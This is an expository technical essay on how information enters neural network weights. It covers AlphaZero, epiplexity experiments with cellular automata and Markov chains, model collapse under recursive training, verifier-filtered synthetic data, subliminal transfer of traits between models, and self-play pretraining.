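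AlphaZero trained on fewer than 3 billion positions, a negligible fraction of all possible positions. Arguably, it plays well in the others only because its network and search suit games in which similar positions usually have similar values. However, Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so the assumptions built into the network and search can't include much about chess in particular, and they don't explain how knowledge of specific openings got into the weights.

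Random networks almost never beat Stockfish, so training added a great deal of information if we measure it by rarity among random networks. Nobody knows the exact fraction that would win. If we instead measure rarity among the networks that this training program produces from different seeds, a strong player is probably typical and the figure is close to zero, but neither figure shows where the information came from.

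The shortest description of the network is probably the rules, training code and seed, but it is useful only to a receiver who can repeat the training. Description length alone gives no reason to prefer that receiver to one who can't.

The remaining account is that computation created the information, for observers who can't repeat that computation. Finzi and colleagues argue that, for such an observer, a description of AlphaZero's algorithm differs from the result of running it for thousands of chip-hours. This account best explains why the weights are worth having. But they didn't measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games (the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from them), so their account relies on experiments with simpler systems.

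### Inferring what the generator left out

Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. To predict the name when the detective reveals it, a model has to work out the murderer from the clues, which the novelist never had to do.

Finzi and colleagues first test this idea with rule 30, a chaotic cellular automaton. The generator draws a random row of 32 cells and applies the rule four times. They delete the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5, and train a transformer to predict the final row from the rest of that row. With three cells missing, there are eight possible starting rows. Each cell of the final row can rule some of them out, and once only one is left, the rest of the final row is predictable. An ideal predictor therefore needs 3 bits for the whole row,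 or h bits in general, and the transformers reach this minimum.

The compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network learned to try all 2ʰ possibilities. The estimated epiplexity also rose when cells were missing. The generator only runs the rule forwards, so it contains no procedure for working out missing cells.

However, a short program could try all 32 possibilities for five missing cells. This takes 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 cell updates for each row, whereas a transformer of the size used here performs hundreds of millions of operations. The estimate therefore reflects what transformers learn rather than epiplexity as strictly defined, as in the comparison of rules 15, 30 and 54.

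The second experiment uses Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous symbol. A chain with eight symbols is defined by a table with eight rows, one for each possible previous symbol. The generator draws a random table and uses it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The transformer receives the table with some rows missing, then predicts the sequence.

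The transformer can look up the probabilities in the rows it can see, as the generator does, but it has to estimate those in a missing row by counting. If B has followed A in 15 of 20 cases so far, B should get a probability of roughly 75 per cent the next time A appears. When only some rows were missing, the transformers' final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. They learned to look up probabilities before they learned to count. The estimated epiplexity was higher in these cases than when all the rows were present or all were missing.

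The generator never counts anything, so the model learned a method that its source doesn't use. Finzi and colleagues expect the same of any model that has to calculate the probability of data, not just of models that predict one symbol at a time. A variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, has a separate network for this, which infers the hidden causes of an image. Training uses this network as well as the one that turns causes into images, but generating images doesn't require it.

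### Rules for moving patterns

The result is different for Rule 54, because a model with enough computation no longer needs the learned structure. Finzi and colleagues trained some transformers to predict the row after 64 steps directly. Other transformers wrote out a row every four steps, and the extra rows counted towards both description length and computation.

At smaller compute budgets, the direct predictors gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with compute. A network that can't run all 64 steps can still learn that certain patterns move at a fixed speed and what happens when two of them collide. With more compute, it can learn more such regularities. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step transformers suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which makes knowing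 the patterns unnecessary. Writing out a row only every 8, 16 or 32 steps gave no advantage.

Noguer i Alonso argues that, for some data generated by short deterministic programs, a similar measure must first rise, then fall once the observer has enough computing power to recover the program and its seed.

In another test, Finzi and colleagues used the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system in which small errors grow exponentially. They trained a language model to predict the state after errors had grown by a factor of about 10¹³. Seeing the starting state barely changed the model's loss, so it couldn't predict the path. But it learned how often the system visits each region, which forms a butterfly shape that is hard to predict from the equations without a long simulation.

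### Training on a model's own output

The generators in these experiments follow their rules exactly, but a model trained on another model's output learns from an imperfect copy of the original data. If each model in a series is trained only on the output of the one before, then by the data processing inequality, information about the original data can't increase from one model to the next.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when models are trained on the output of earlier models. The main cause is that every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. Rare cases therefore disappear first. Further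 errors can arise when the network can't represent the data exactly or training doesn't find the best weights.

Shumailov and colleagues show that, in an idealised case where each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample perfectly, the series ends with one value repeated forever. They also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the curve's spread shrinks to zero with probability 1.

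They also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, by fine-tuning each generation on text generated by the previous one. Fine-tuning on the original Wikipedia text had lowered the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 115 to 34. Later generations still learned part of the task from generated text, but did worse than the first. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, although those runs made twice as many passes over the data.

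The models' text became more predictable on average, but it also contained more sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Some of the lost variety may come from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search keeps only the most probable continuations, so the output was already less varied than text sampled from the model's own probabilities would have been.

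Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new data on the internet usually adds to old data instead of replacing it. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

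A larger dataset alone didn't explain this, since models still got worse when the replacement data grew at the same rate, only more slowly. For linear models, the theory gives a simple reason. Relative to the error of the first model, the error after n generations grows roughly as follows:

- if new data replace old data: 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or n in total;
- if a growing synthetic dataset replaces old data: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 5.2 after 100 generations and has no limit;
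- if data accumulate: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping the original data limits the damage from training on generated data, but limiting error doesn't add information. The language models that improved slightly had also trained for more steps. Image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so synthetic data can be a good source for a smaller model.

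Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that its severity depends on strong assumptions. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) estimates the probability that a rare part of the data will fall below a chosen fraction of its original share, which is a stricter test than total collapse.

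### What a verifier supplies

A model can generate better answers than it can pick out. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues (a standard set of numbers that describes a matrix) of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first answer was within 1 per cent of the truth for 20.2 per cent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 per cent of matrices, but the candidate the model gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent.

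A person, a program or another model can act as a verifier, supplying at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits by choosing one of 50 candidates. Feng and colleagues found that models trained on unselected output were worse than the model that generated it, but that even imperfect selection could make them better.

They also work out how good the verifier must be in a two-class problem with unlimited data. Suppose it keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

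1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the opposite of the truth if it is above. For example, a verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones can cope with an error rate of up to 75 per cent. If 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it keeps 180 of those and 360 of the 400 correct ones, so two-thirds of the remaining labels are correct. The sharp threshold depends on having unlimited data. In a summarisation test, the more capable Llama-3 was also a worse selector of Llama-2's output than Llama-2 was.

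These gains don't conflict with the data processing inequality, provided that we count the verifier as an input. Let T be the task, D the original data, V the record of which outputs the verifier accepted and W the final weights. If the code and seed don't depend on the task,

I(T;W) ≤ I(T;D) + I(T;V|D).

The last term can't exceed the number of bits in the verifier's decisions. If the verifier accepts a tenth of 200,000 outputs, its decisions contain at most about 94,000 bits, and far fewer of those bits may be about the task. If the verifier is a model trained only on D, its decisions follow from D, so the last term is zero apart from any knowledge its designers put into its code.

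In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe verification as a way to inject information. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a verifier kept only the 10% of images that looked most realistic. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Image quality collapsed when they retrained the generator without the verifier.

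The best verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator, so some of the information came from outside the generator's original 500. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse. The test on news summaries also had an outside source of information, because the verifier scored the model's output against summaries written by people.

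Yi and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a linear model moves it towards the verifier's belief. With enough samples, each round multiplies the expected squared distance from that belief by at most ρ², where ρ is less than 1. If ρ is 0.9, less than 2 per cent of the original expected squared distance remains after 20 rounds. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve at first because random errors shrink, then stop improving or get worse as it moves closer to the verifier's biased belief.

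*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments that used a reward to filter synthetic data. Performance rose and then fell when the amount of data per round stayed constant, but improved more steadily when the amount increased. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than a full human-written dataset. This can happen because the selected subset can contain fewer errors than the human-written data or suit the model better.

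AlphaZero also trains on its own output, with the rules of chess as its verifier. The rules take few bits to describe, but they score every finished game without error. AlphaZero can therefore keep improving its training examples by computing more, whereas a model that learns about the outside world needs a verifier that contains information about that world.

### Traits in unrelated data

A model's output can also pass on information that a reader wouldn't notice. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, cited in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned only on those numbers becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights.

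A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights w, and the teacher's training changes its weights to w + Δ. For a small change, the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs differ from the student's by JΔ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. If the two started from different weights, Δ would no longer describe the difference between them, and the argument would fail.

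The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how much the student's behaviour will change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on traits. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when training could change every weight. It also depended on details such as whether the prompt contained the same opening instruction as in training.

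*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also picked up related traits, and that the differences between similar traits became clearer only later in training.

The trait influenced the teacher's choice of numbers, so its transfer doesn't violate the data processing inequality. But one student can learn about cats from a file of numbers from which a reader, or a student with different starting weights, can learn almost nothing.

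### Self-play without human data

Researchers have recently tried to extend self-play beyond areas with exact rules, such as chess. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrain a model on the output of computer programs. A generator searches the space of all programs for those whose output is most useful to the model, and neither the generator nor the model trains on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues then test whether more self-play improves the model's predictions of natural data. They call their method an initial proof of concept.

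The method could succeed only if natural data resemble the output of programs, an assumption it shares with Solomonoff induction. General skills such as copying, counting and spotting repetition could plausibly transfer from program output to natural data. The model could not learn the name of a country's capital this way, except by luck, because nothing in the training process depends on that name.

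*G-Zero* (2026) starts from language models and uses no external verifier. One model writes questions and hints aimed at another's weaknesses, and the second learns from the hints. The paper claims to prove that models can improve using only feedback they produce themselves.

"Zero data" has a narrower meaning here than it did for AlphaZero, because language models have already trained on a vast amount of human text. Feedback that the models produce themselves can't add facts that the text and the designers left out. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) states a similar condition for progress in its title. The feedback may also be biased, and repeated training could reinforce the bias, as it did with Yi and colleagues' imperfect verifiers.
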